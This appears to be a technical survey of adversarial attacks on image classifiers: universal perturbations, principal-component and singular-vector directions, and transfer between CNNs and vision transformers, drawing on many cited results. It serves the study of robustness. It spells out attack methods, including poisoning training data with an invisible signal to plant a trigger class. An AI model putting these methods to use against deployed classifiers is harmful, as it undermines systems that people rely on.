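The kernel formula is a reason to examine the last principal components, along which the images barely differ. A classifier can respond strongly to such a component without affecting its ordinary accuracy, because the component is almost always close to zero. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, used this to deliberately make classifiers vulnerable to small perturbations.

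Take a linear classifier with weights w, and a direction u of length 1 along which the images do not vary at all, so that u·x = 0 for every image. Replace the weights by

w′ = w + k·u

Every image keeps its old score because the new term adds nothing to it. But the distance from an image to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w′‖, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. On MNIST 3s and 7s, with the last principal component as u, the error rate stayed at 2.0% for every tested k between 0 and 100, while the perturbation needed to change the label kept shrinking.

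Tanay and colleagues then edited the first layer of a fully connected network, trained on photographs of house numbers, so that it responded strongly to the 32 components with the least variance. The network's accuracy remained at 92.0%, but the median length of a successful perturbation fell by a factor of about 22, from 1.5 to 0.067.

Convolutional networks were harder to edit this way because a filter in an early layer covers only a few pixels, which leaves too few independent directions to tilt. The team instead put the weakness into the training data. They took a picture of an apple, kept only the part that lay in the components with the last 0.5% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and added this invisible signal to some of the training images, all labelled as one target class. They made five such signals from different apples and trained separate Wide ResNets, which are CNNs, on each.

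The networks trained with half their images altered classified 94.9% of ordinary test images correctly on average, compared with 95.2% for a network trained on clean data. But adding the signal to a test image made them classify it as the target class. The signal worked almost as well when 0.1% of the training images, or about 50, were altered, and was much less effective at 0.01%.

The clean network was trained on the same photographs, with the same low-variance components, but the signals did not fool it. The experiments therefore support the claim that low-variance components allow someone to build a vulnerable classifier. This is narrower than Tanay and colleagues' conclusion that such components are a sufficient condition for adversarial vulnerabilities. Ordinary training did not make the CNN vulnerable to these five signals, though it may have made it vulnerable to others.

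The team tested no transformers, but the obstacle they met with CNNs would be smaller in a ViT. A three-by-three filter on a colour image has 27 inputs, whereas a standard ViT's first matrix has 768, and natural patches vary very little in many of those dimensions. An attacker with access to the weights could probably tilt that matrix much as Tanay and colleagues tilted the fully connected layer. The CNN experiments cannot show whether ordinary training leaves ViTs sensitive to these low-variance directions.

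### The mean image as a baseline

The simplest statistic is the average of every image in the dataset, regardless of class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried it as a perturbation in their first paper on UAPs. They scaled the mean ImageNet image to a range of L2 lengths, added it to the validation images, and recorded how often CaffeNet's label changed. At a length of 2,000, the mean image had a much lower fooling rate than their optimised pattern, which reached 85%.

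This is to be expected because adding the overall mean moves all the classes together, so it doesn't cancel the differences between them. The mean of a million varied photographs is also close to a plain colour. A length of 2,000, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is a slight change in brightness. The result is a useful lower baseline for CNNs, but it isn't evidence against class means or principal components.

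### Auto-encoders fitted to a few photographs

Li and colleagues had much more success on ImageNet with auto-encoders fitted to at most 20 photographs. They compared several ways of training the attacker's model, which helps to show what made the perturbations effective. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight target CNNs on perturbed photographs at two L-infinity budgets. Their average accuracy on unaltered photographs was 88%.

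| What the attacker trained | Budget 20.4 | Budget 25.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 photographs | 82% | 81% |
| Auto-encoder that copies its input | 65% | 58% |
| Auto-encoder that reassembles shuffled pieces | 54% | 46% |
| Auto-encoder that turns rotated photographs upright | 53% | 45% |
| Auto-encoder that outputs one chosen photograph per class | 46% | 34% |
| The same with 20 decoders | 43% | 31% |
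| ResNet-50, 1.2 million photographs | 39% | 36% |

The ordinary classifier overfitted its 20 photographs and was nearly useless as a source. An auto-encoder trained to copy photographs, without labels, lowered the targets' accuracy by 30 percentage points at the larger budget. Adding class labels increased the drop to 56 points, so about half the effect came from learning how photographs look.

The last stage of the attack changes the photograph to push the encoder's output as far as possible in a chosen direction, which normally comes from a first round of gradient steps. When Li and colleagues skipped that round and used a photograph from the other class to set the direction, average accuracy was 32.5%, almost as low as with the full method. This variation resembles a class-mean shift that uses a single image in place of a class mean, except that the attacker measures the difference in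 the encoder's features rather than in pixels.

At the larger budget, the best version of the method reduced accuracy to 16% on MobileNet v2 and 19% on VGG-19, but only to 45% on PNASNet. The method also worked on faces. Using only ten photographs of two people, it lowered the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system from 100% to 15%.

Raising the budget from 20.4 to 25.5 lowered the targets' accuracy by another 12 points for the best auto-encoder but by only 3 for the ResNet-50, which is why the auto-encoder is behind at the smaller budget and ahead at the larger one. Li and colleagues also report visible artefacts, somewhat like moiré patterns, in their perturbed images at the larger budget. Some of the success may therefore come from strong regular texture, which an attacker could draw without any photographs.

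The auto-encoder is also a poor fit for comparing CNNs and ViTs because it is a convolutional network. Its perturbations may reflect how convolutions process images as well as the 20 photographs, and their success against eight more CNNs cannot show how much each contributes.

### The missing test on ImageNet

A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests class means or principal components on both CNNs and ViTs at ImageNet scale. The search was not aimed specifically at discriminant directions, which are class-mean differences corrected for the variance within each class, like (1, 20) in the two-coordinate example.

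Researchers regularly use the images and networks needed to test directions computed from images and labels alone. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with five CNNs and four transformer-based networks, including a ViT and a Swin, but it compared only attacks that optimise a perturbation against a source network. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) examined how much universal attacks gain when the attacker has the target's training data and knows how many classes it has. These attacks also start from a trained source network, so the results show how much the data helps an attacker who trains a network on it.

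The results on small images are a poor guide to what a direct test would find. Even for ordinary transfer attacks, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation* notes that methods that perform alike on CIFAR-10 can perform differently on ImageNet, perhaps because ImageNet images have many more dimensions. Class means call for caution for more specific reasons too.

MNIST digits are all the same size and centred in the image, so the average 7 still looks like a 7. A dog in an ImageNet photograph may be anywhere, at any scale and in any pose. The average of more than a thousand such photographs is probably a smooth blur, brownish for one class and greenish for another, so the difference between two class averages would be mainly a gentle change of colour. A smooth perturbation already had much less effect on the MNIST CNN than on the other models, and a network that classifies photographs well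 probably doesn't depend much on average colour.

If the class means were close together, the required step would be short, but it would fool only a classifier that uses the difference between them. A linear classifier on raw pixels uses this difference, but it performs badly on ImageNet.

Sampling error is also larger. Suppose pixel values within a class have a standard deviation of 60 on the scale from 0 to 255. With about 1,300 photographs per class, the error in the difference between two class means has an L2 length of about 900, nearly half of the 2,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed for a whole perturbation. If the true difference is small, the computed direction will partly reflect which photographs are in the dataset. Under an L-infinity budget, the sign step makes this worse because it increases even tiny differences to the maximum allowed size.

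With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 pairs of class means, and the attacker must choose one of 999 target classes for each photograph, a choice that does not arise in the two-class task. A photograph of a dog may be easy to push towards a similar breed and almost impossible to push towards a lorry, so a reported success rate would depend heavily on how the experimenter picks the target class.

Low-variance components might do better at this scale. Tanay and colleagues argue that the share of directions with almost no variance rises with image resolution, and suggest that this partly explains why ImageNet networks are hard to defend. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a CNN or a ViT could have become sensitive to many more of these directions during ordinary training.

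## Experiments with directions pooled from a network's gradients

Directions pooled from a trained network's responses have fooled CNNs on ImageNet far more often than any direction computed from data statistics alone. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the first of these pooled directions in 2016 by working through photographs one at a time. Their algorithm starts with a pattern v of all zeros. Whenever adding v to a photograph leaves the network's label unchanged, the algorithm finds the smallest extra step that would change the label, adds that step to v, and trims v back to the maximum allowed size. It goes through the photographs several times, until v fools the network on a chosen share of them.

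Patterns computed from 10,000 photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 10, fooled six CNNs on 78% to 94% of new photographs. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 photographs (fewer than one per class) fooled the network on more than 30% of new photographs. The networks mostly assigned the perturbed photographs to a few "dominant" labels, although the algorithm had no target label.

The patterns also transferred among the six CNNs, fooling them on 39% to 74% of photographs. Those from VGG-16 transferred best, fooling each of the other five networks on at least 55%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fine-tuned VGG-F on photographs carrying such patterns. A new pattern computed for the fine-tuned network still fooled it on 76% of photographs, down from 94%, and repeating the procedure did not help.

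### Why one pattern works on many photographs

The shortest step that changes a photograph's label is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these steps for many photographs, scaled each to length 1 and put them into a matrix. They then computed its singular vectors, the directions that account for as much of the collection as possible. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, so a few directions accounted for a large part of the collection. This would not happen if the boundary faced unrelated ways near different photographs.

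To test whether these directions matter, the team drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise and 85% for the optimised pattern. Much of the network's sensitivity therefore lies in a small part of pixel space, although the choice of direction within it still matters.

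Many different patterns can fool the same network. When the team changed the order of the photographs, the algorithm produced new patterns for GoogLeNet, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Because two patterns from one network can be almost perpendicular, a near-zero cosine similarity between patterns from two networks is poor evidence that the networks have different weaknesses.

### Singular vectors as universal perturbations

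Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, replaced the photograph-by-photograph search with a single calculation. They used a hidden layer's Jacobian, a table of how fast each of the layer's outputs changes as each pixel value changes. If Jᵢ is the Jacobian at photograph i, a small pattern δ changes the layer's outputs by about Jᵢδ. The method looks for the δ that

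maximises Σ ‖Jᵢδ‖_q^q subject to ‖δ‖∞ = 10

where q sets how much weight the largest changes receive. With q = 2 and an L2 budget, the answer would be the top singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked into one matrix. The calculation uses no labels and no loss, only the disturbance to a hidden layer, which the later layers may pass on to the output.

Storing the stacked matrix for 64 photographs would take about 30 terabytes. The power method avoids storing it by repeatedly multiplying a trial pattern by the Jacobians and their transposes, which needs only ordinary passes through the network.

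With 64 photographs and the best layer for each network, the patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 test photographs, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. With only 16 photographs, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. The 2016 algorithm reached only about 20% with 128 photographs and needed roughly 3,000 to reach 60%.

The VGG-19 pattern also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of photographs and ResNet50 on 47%, more than each network's own pattern did. The ResNet50 pattern fooled the two VGG networks on 38% to 39%. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that their best patterns resemble the images that most strongly activate edge detectors in a CNN's early layers. They suggest that CNNs of any design learn to detect edges, so a pattern full of false edges disrupts all of them. The method also works on transformers, but only weakly. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi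 and Oseledets (2024) report that such patterns fooled the DeiT they came from on 31% of photographs, and the ViT they came from on 26%.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) simplified the calculation further in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*. They attack each photograph separately with any existing method, scale each perturbation to length 1, stack the results as rows of a matrix, and take the top singular vector v. In the simplest version, the rows are the loss gradients themselves.

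Their theorem says when this should work. Let aᵢ be the scaled attack on image i, and let λ be the average of (v·aᵢ)², which equals 1 if all the attacks lie on one line. Assume that any step fools the network if it goes at least as far along aᵢ as the original attack did. For any number c below √λ, a step along v then has a fooling rate of at least

P − (1 − λ)/(1 − c²)

where P is the fooling rate of the single-image attacks. The step is 1/c times as long as the longest of those attacks. With λ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the step is twice that length and loses at most 13 percentage points. With λ = 0.3 and the same c, it could lose 93 points, so the guarantee is almost empty.

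The proof also requires the attacker to add v to some images and subtract it from others, depending on the sign of v·aᵢ. If the attacker uses one sign for every image, the guaranteed rate falls by half. The theorem therefore gives a stronger guarantee for a fixed direction than for a fixed perturbation.

In the experiments, the gradient version used 64 photographs and a single sign. At an L2 length of 4% of the average photograph's, it fooled VGG-19 on 13% of photographs and ResNet50 on 10%, hardly more than random noise of the same relative length had achieved on CaffeNet. At a length of 14%, the rates were 38% and 28%. The 2016 algorithm did about as well when limited to the same 64 photographs. Khrulkov and Oseledets' patterns were much stronger. Their L-infinity budget of 10 allows a length of up to about 8% of the average photograph's, and at 7% Kamath and colleagues fooled VGG-19 on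 only 21% of photographs. A plausible reason is that Khrulkov and Oseledets searched for the best layer and the best value of q. Kamath and colleagues did not test transfer.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, extend the argument from one direction to the top k. Let s be the share of the gradients' squared length that the k directions capture, after scaling every gradient to length 1. The share of images whose gradient has at least a fraction α of its length inside this space is then at least

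1 − (1 − s)/(1 − α²)

The penalty has the same form as in Kamath and colleagues' theorem, with s in place of λ. This helps explain why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could use 100 directions when no single one accounts for most of the boundary.

For comparison, k random directions in a space of d dimensions capture about √(k/d) of a gradient's length. A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528, so 100 random directions capture about 2.6%. One random direction captures about 0.26%, so the cosine between two unrelated directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.003.

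### Letting the sign and size vary

If a network's designer knows a universal perturbation δ in advance, the network can undo it by subtracting δ from every input. Choi and Farnia use this observation to prove a theorem about a game in which the attacker first picks δ and the designer then picks the network with the lowest loss on the perturbed images. If the designer's collection includes, for every network and every possible shift, a version of that network that first shifts its input by that amount, then the lowest loss is the same for every δ, including δ = 0, so no fixed pattern gives the attacker an advantage.

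Choi and Farnia see this as a reason universal perturbations transfer poorly. The assumption suits some architectures better than others. A ViT adds a learned vector to each patch, so it can cancel any fixed pattern by changing those vectors. An ordinary convolutional layer adds the same offset at every position, so it can cancel a uniform tint but not a detailed pattern, unless the designer adds a separate offset for every pixel. More importantly, the target in a transfer test usually hasn't been trained to resist the pattern. The theorem covers a worst case and doesn't predict how often a pattern transfers between normally trained networks.

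Subtracting a fixed pattern no longer works if the attacker can choose the sign and size of each step along δ. A network could still remove each image's component along δ, but it would lose any useful information in that component.

The best direction is then approximately a principal component, as the first section mentioned, and the reason takes only a few steps. Let gᵢ be the loss gradient at image i. A step τδ raises the loss by about τ(δ·gᵢ). Choi and Farnia replace the hard limit on size with a penalty of (λ/2)τ², where λ is now a constant that sets the cost of large steps. The best step for image i is then τ = (δ·gᵢ)/λ, which gives a net gain of

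(δ·gᵢ)² / 2λ

The best δ of length 1 is therefore the one with the largest average of (δ·gᵢ)², which is the top principal component of the gradients, taken without subtracting their mean. Squaring removes the sign, so opposite gradients no longer cancel as they do in the mean gradient. Unlike Kamath and colleagues, Choi and Farnia do not scale the gradients to length 1, so images with large gradients count for more.

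They also prove that a simplified version of their game has a best non-zero direction. One condition is that the gradient matrix has a unique top singular vector for every network that minimises a combination of the loss and the matrix's largest singular value. They found a unique top singular value in the networks they examined, but these networks were trained in the ordinary way and did not minimise that combination. Without a unique top vector, the theorem gives a space of several directions.

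### Results for six CNNs

Choi and Farnia tested six CNNs on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, AlexNet, VGG-19 and EfficientNetV2-S. The L2 budget was 10% of the average image's L2 norm, 2.5 times the relative budget that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed. The table compares directions of free sign and size with ordinary universal perturbations computed by gradient ascent. It also includes results for TinyImageNet, a reduced dataset with 200 classes, for which ResNet-34 replaced ResNet-50.

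| Dataset and method | Fooling rate on the source | Fooling rate on the other five CNNs | Average over the 30 pairs | Size of the cosine between two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, free sign and size | 90–97% | 45–80% | 63% | 0.13–0.35 |
| ImageNet, fixed perturbation | 56–80% | 11–64% | 42% | 0.00–0.01 |
| TinyImageNet, free sign and size | 97–99% | 67–96% | 84% | 0.17–0.79 |
| TinyImageNet, fixed perturbation | 90–98% | 69–94% | 84% | 0.00–0.05 |

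The published formula for the transfer score counts one group of images twice. However, when the source and target are the same network, the scores equal the ordinary fooling rates, so the misprint probably did not affect the results.

On ImageNet, the free directions transferred better than ordinary universal perturbations for all 30 pairs of source and target networks. It is less clear whether varying the step caused the improvement. When Choi and Farnia applied their principal component at one fixed size and sign, it still fooled the source networks on 87% to 94% of photographs. That was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than with a variable step, but 12 to 36 points higher than with the ordinary universal perturbations. On the source networks, then, most of the improvement came from a better direction.

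Choi and Farnia report transfer results only for the version with a varying step, and they do not specify which network determines the step's sign and size. If the target network does, the attacker needs access to it for every image, and the comparison with a fixed pattern is not a fair test of transfer.

The cosines of 0.13 to 0.35 are about 50 to 135 times the size expected of random directions in the full pixel space. But those random directions look like fine noise, while Choi and Farnia's principal components are visibly more regular, and smooth patterns have far fewer ways to differ from one another. Random directions within a shared space of about 16 dimensions would have cosines of the same average size. The six CNNs may therefore be sensitive to the same small set of patterns, or may just be more sensitive to smooth patterns in general, without sharing any single direction. Even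 at a cosine of 0.35, the component that two directions share contains only 12% of each one's squared length.

Five of the 15 ImageNet cosines are negative, but this doesn't prevent transfer, because a principal component has no preferred sign and an attacker who can choose the sign can step either way along it. The directions from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have a cosine of −0.29, yet each fooled the other network, on 74% and 80% of photographs.

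The signs of the cosines in the published tables are unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the published cosines place DenseNet-121's direction 43 degrees from ResNet-34's and 57 degrees from ResNet-18's. The two ResNet directions can therefore be at most 100 degrees apart, but their cosine of −0.70 corresponds to 134 degrees. The three values are compatible if the signs are ignored. Perhaps the computation produced an arbitrary sign each time it ran.

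The size of the cosine is also a poor predictor of transfer. DenseNet-121 and EfficientNetV2-S have the smallest overlap on ImageNet, 0.13, but directions transfer between them with fooling rates of 71% and 76%. AlexNet and EfficientNetV2-S have a larger overlap, 0.32, but lower fooling rates, 45% and 55%. On TinyImageNet, fixed perturbations with almost no overlap transferred as well on average as the free directions.

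These results are compatible because a direction can change the target's labels without being the one the target is most sensitive to. The large budget also helps. With a cosine of 0.3, a 10% step has a 3% component along the target's own top direction, and on TinyImageNet a step of just 2% along a network's own direction changed 31% to 49% of its labels. The remaining 91% of the transferred step's squared length lies along other directions, and the target may be sensitive to some of those too.

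The TinyImageNet networks were also only 30% to 54% accurate on unaltered images, so many of their predictions were probably easy to change. Choi and Farnia's comparison does not include a drawn pattern or random noise at the same perturbation budget, so it cannot show how much of the transfer depends on the pooled gradients.

### Principal components of small patches

Networks may respond more similarly to local texture than to whole images. In *Energy Attack*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021) computed a separate adversarial perturbation for each image on one network, cut the perturbations into small patches, and computed the principal components of the patches. To attack a new network, they drew components at random, favouring those with the largest eigenvalues, and tiled them over part of an image, keeping each change only if it raised the new network's loss.

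The patches came from ResNets trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the targets were ImageNet networks, attacked with an L-infinity budget of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. With patches from an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the attack succeeded on every image and needed on average 13 queries for VGG-16, 20 for ResNet-18 and 91 for Inception V3. Square Attack, a similar search that uses coloured squares and no source network, needed 24, 34 and 207. For a ViT, both methods needed 125. Because the patch attack queries the target after every change and builds a separate perturbation for each image, its success rate does not measure transfer. The lower query counts on the CNNs do suggest that patches from one CNN are a useful starting point for attacking another.

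Shi and colleagues also compared the components directly, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet. Components of 5-by-5 patches were similar across networks, but the similarity fell to the level of random patches as the patches grew to 28 by 28. Choi and Farnia did find overlaps between whole-image directions, but they compared networks trained on the same dataset, whereas most of Shi and colleagues' pairs had been trained on different ones. Networks may share local texture whatever their training images, and share larger patterns only when trained on the same images, though neither experiment was designed to test this.

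Shi and colleagues also trained a small CNN and a fully connected network on MNIST digits with random labels. The patch components of the two networks were similar to each other and to those of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but untrained networks with the same two architectures showed little similarity. Shi and colleagues conclude that the patches are independent of datasets and intrinsic to vision architectures. That conclusion is doubtful, because the architectures alone did not produce the similarity in the untrained networks. A better reading is that training on images produces it, even when the labels carry no information. The statistics of small image regions could then matter more for these patches than the differences between classes.

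### Fixed patterns that transfer better

Later work shows that a fixed pattern can also transfer well if the attacker computes it differently. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues keep changing the source network while they compute the pattern. For each batch of photographs, they first adjust the network's weights slightly to lower its loss on the unperturbed photographs, then adjust the photographs to lower the loss further, and finally change the pattern to raise the loss. The permitted adjustments grow over 20 passes through the data. Because the weights keep changing, a pattern that relies on one exact set of them does little to raise the loss.

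Here the weights adapt only to images without the pattern, whereas in the game in Choi and Farnia's theorem, the network's designer responds to the pattern. This setup is closer to a real transfer attack, where the target network comes from ordinary training.

With 10,000 photographs and an L-infinity budget of 10, the dynamic method had fooling rates of 93% to 98% on the source networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152). Its patterns fooled the target network on an average of 64% of photographs across the 20 pairs of different networks, compared with 56% for plain gradient ascent and 40% for the 2016 algorithm. With 500 photographs, the dynamic method averaged 59%, while plain gradient ascent fell to 32%.

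Choi and Farnia's fixed perturbations averaged 42% with a different set of CNNs and a slightly larger L2 length. So some universal perturbations seem to transfer poorly partly because of how the attacker computes them, and not only because every image gets the same pattern.

Fooling rates varied widely between pairs of networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, and the pattern from each fooled the other on 94% to 96% of photographs. AlexNet's pattern fooled ResNet-152 on only 39%. Zhang and colleagues also tried patterns from transformers on CNNs but did not test the reverse.

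*Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) defines a "transferability gap" as the difference between the loss a pattern causes on the source network with the images used to compute it and the loss it causes on the target network with new images. This theoretical analysis does not help to predict transfer between convolutional and transformer networks. A small gap doesn't mean a successful attack, because a pattern that has no effect on either network can also have a small gap.

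Most of the analysis concerns new images on the same network. If replacing one image in the attacker's collection barely changes the pattern, the pattern should cause about as much loss on new images as on the old ones. Jin and colleagues add random noise to each step of the computation and prove an upper bound on this sensitivity. The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows, then rises slowly towards a constant.

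They also identify a problem with methods that trim the pattern so that every perturbed image keeps valid pixel values. If a pixel is black in one photograph and white in another, the pattern can only brighten it in the first and only darken it in the second, so a pattern that satisfies both limits cannot change that pixel. Jin and colleagues therefore use a single limit based on the average of the ranges the individual images allow.

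When the target network differs from the source, their bound adds a term proportional to the distance between the two networks' parameters. They assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture, so that both networks have the same list of parameters. A ResNet and a ViT have different lists, so the distance is undefined and the bound does not apply to transfer between the two families.

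## Attacks made for single images, between the two families

A perturbation made for a single image can follow the gradient at that image, so it is much less constrained than a fixed direction. The rate at which such perturbations transfer between CNNs and ViTs is therefore a natural comparison for dataset-derived directions. In 2021 that rate appeared very low. Later results vary so much with the attack, the target and the way of counting that no single figure describes transfer between the two families.

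### The first tests

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) paired four ViTs with four ResNets. Each network had three versions, pretrained on 1.3 million, about 13 million or 300 million images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. For 1,000 photographs, the team computed perturbations on one network of a pair in eight gradient steps and tested them on the other. No pixel value could change by more than 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the accuracy of one pair, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101.

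| Pretraining images | ResNet, no attack | ResNet, own perturbations | ResNet, ViT's perturbations | ViT, no attack | ViT, own perturbations | ViT, ResNet's perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.4% | 2.0% | 75.5% | 77.8% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| 13 million | 82.1% | 10.5% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 10.3% | 82.9% |
| 300 million | 82.2% | 8.1% | 79.7% | 85.6% | 5.4% | 85.2% |

Across all four pairs and three versions, perturbations from the other family lowered the accuracy of the ResNets by at most 2.5 percentage points and that of the ViTs by at most 1.3. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that adversarial patterns do not transfer between the two architectures. But they did not test a ResNet's perturbations on a different ResNet, and a change of one grey level might fail on any network except the one it was made for.

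The same networks did share errors on unaltered photographs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested them on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. A ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet labelled 7.0% of them correctly, compared with 6.3% for a ResNet-101.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, allowed perturbations almost 16 times as large. They compared three ViTs, two ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs pretrained on a larger image collection. For every pair of networks, they chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that both labelled correctly, ran three gradient attacks on the source network, and reported the one that transferred best to the other. The table averages their results by type of network, with the range in brackets.

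| Source | ViT targets | BiT targets | ResNet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 59% (28–91%) | 33% (26–41%) | 37% (23–44%) |
| BiT | 10% (8–14%) | 26% (25–28%) | 18% (12–25%) |
| ResNet | 24% (19–27%) | 40% (24–55%) | 88% (87–89%) |

(The paper contradicts itself about which network is the source in each row. These averages follow the table's caption, which agrees with the examples in the text.)

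Mahmood and colleagues describe transfer between ViTs, ResNets and BiT models as remarkably low. It was low even between ResNets and BiT models, which are both CNNs. ResNets mislabelled 37% of the photographs perturbed for ViTs but only 18% of those perturbed for BiT models. Perturbations made for ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 on 86.7% of photographs but the larger BiT model on only 24.4%, about the same rate as for the ViTs.

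ViT perturbations also fooled CNNs more often (on 35% of photographs on average) than CNN perturbations fooled ViTs (17%), and shared data cannot explain this difference. Part of it comes from the BiT models, whose perturbations transferred poorly to every type of network, including other BiT models.

For most photographs, some perturbation within the budget fools both a ViT and a BiT model, but an attack on only one of them usually doesn't find it. Mahmood and colleagues also attacked a defence that picks one of the two models at random for each image. Their attack adds the two networks' gradients together and weights the ViT's gradient by a map of its attention. On ImageNet it succeeded 91.8% of the time. If the defence picks each network equally often, that figure is the average of the two error rates, so at least 83.6% of the perturbed photographs must fool both networks. Perturbations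 made on the same ViT alone had fooled the BiT model on only 26.3% of photographs.

### Stronger attacks from the same source

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the results depend heavily on the attack method. The benchmark uses 1,000 photographs, an L-infinity budget of 16 and eight ordinary networks, four of them transformers. The transformers are the standard ViT; PiT, which adds pooling steps between its attention layers; Swin, which limits attention to small windows and merges patches in deeper layers; and Visformer, which uses convolutions in its early layers. The table gives the share of perturbed photographs that each target mislabelled.

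| Source and attack | VGG-16 | ViT | PiT | Swin | Visformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, repeated gradient steps | 36.5% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 15.7% | 14.4% |
| ResNet-50, steps with momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 28.1% | 26.2% |
| Four CNNs together, steps with momentum | (a source) | 32.2% | 52.6% | 65.3% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-50, MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 80.8% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-50, OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 95.3% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

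Repeated gradient steps fool ResNet-50 on 99.6% of photographs but barely affect the ViT, because the perturbation fits the details of one network. Momentum, a running average of earlier gradients, reduces this overfitting. MEF searches for perturbations whose neighbours also cause a high loss, so that success does not depend on exact pixel values. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the photograph. It needs many more gradient computations than the plain attack but uses the same source network and perturbation budget.

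These results contradict the belief of 2021. An attack made from a single CNN can fool a ViT on nine photographs in ten, although the simple attacks of the time fooled it on far fewer. A fixed pattern that fooled the ViT on 30% of photographs would beat the momentum attack from ResNet-50 but fall far short of OPS, so any comparison between fixed directions and single-image attacks has to specify the attack.

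### Whether convolutions explain the order

When the attack is made against four CNNs together, its success rate on transformers is lowest for ViT, higher for PiT, and higher still for Swin and Visformer. The obvious explanation is that some targets resemble CNNs more than others, from ViT, which has no pooling or local layers, to Visformer, which contains ordinary convolutions.

Much of the benchmark fits this account. On ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues tested 46 attacks that change either the gradient calculation or the input image. In all 46, the ViT had the lowest error rate of the four transformers and PiT the second lowest. The order of Swin and Visformer varied between attacks.

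Attacks that must produce one chosen wrong label give stronger evidence. L2T, which learns the best way to transform the photograph at each step, produced the chosen label on 41.5% of photographs for ViT, 75.3% for PiT, 84.3% for Swin, 93.6% for Visformer and 80.5% for VGG-16. DeCoWA reached 58.3% on Visformer and 20.7% on VGG-16. By this measure, Visformer, a transformer with convolutional layers, shares more class-specific features with ResNet-50 than VGG-16, another CNN, does.

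The results in the other direction are harder to reconcile with the idea that resemblance to the source decides the outcome. Wang and colleagues ran ten attacks designed for ViT sources. Of the three remaining transformers, PiT is the closest to a ViT, yet it was the hardest to fool in nine of the ten attacks. In all ten, VGG-16 mislabelled more photographs than PiT did. One of these attacks, TGR, damps extreme gradients inside the ViT. Its success rates were 61% on PiT, 69% on Visformer and 75% on Swin, an average of 69%. The four CNNs also averaged 69%, from 58% for ResNet-50 to 80% for VGG-16.

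So the difference may arise partly because Swin and Visformer are easier to fool, whatever the source model. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a similar difference in *ViT-EnsembleAttack* when the attacker has full access to the models. Their basic attack on four transformers at once fooled Visformer on nearly all photographs, but fooled ViT-B/16 and a version of DeiT (a ViT with a more data-efficient training method) on fewer than 80%. All four transformers were source models for the attack, so the difference cannot come from resemblance to a CNN source.

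Mahmood and colleagues also tested a hybrid network, which combines a ResNet-50 with transformer layers, on CIFAR-10. Perturbations made on a small ResNet fooled the hybrid on 9.7% of images, hardly more than the 9.0% for a ViT-B/16. Perturbations made on a BiT model fooled the hybrid on 4.7% and the ViT on 10.9%. But perturbations made on the hybrid fooled the ResNets on 27% to 29% of images, roughly twice the 14% for those made on the ViT-B/16.

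Given the results with chosen labels, convolutional structure probably raises transfer from CNNs, but it does not fully explain how the four transformers rank. They also differ in factors the benchmark does not hold constant, such as size and training. A dataset-derived direction that fooled Swin or Visformer would therefore be weaker evidence about transformers in general than one that fooled a standard ViT.

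### Networks trained to resist perturbations

The order of the two families can reverse. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on three ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. They tested them on six versions each of DenseNet-121, a CNN, and ViT-B/16. All of the networks, including the ResNet-18s, had undergone some form of adversarial training.

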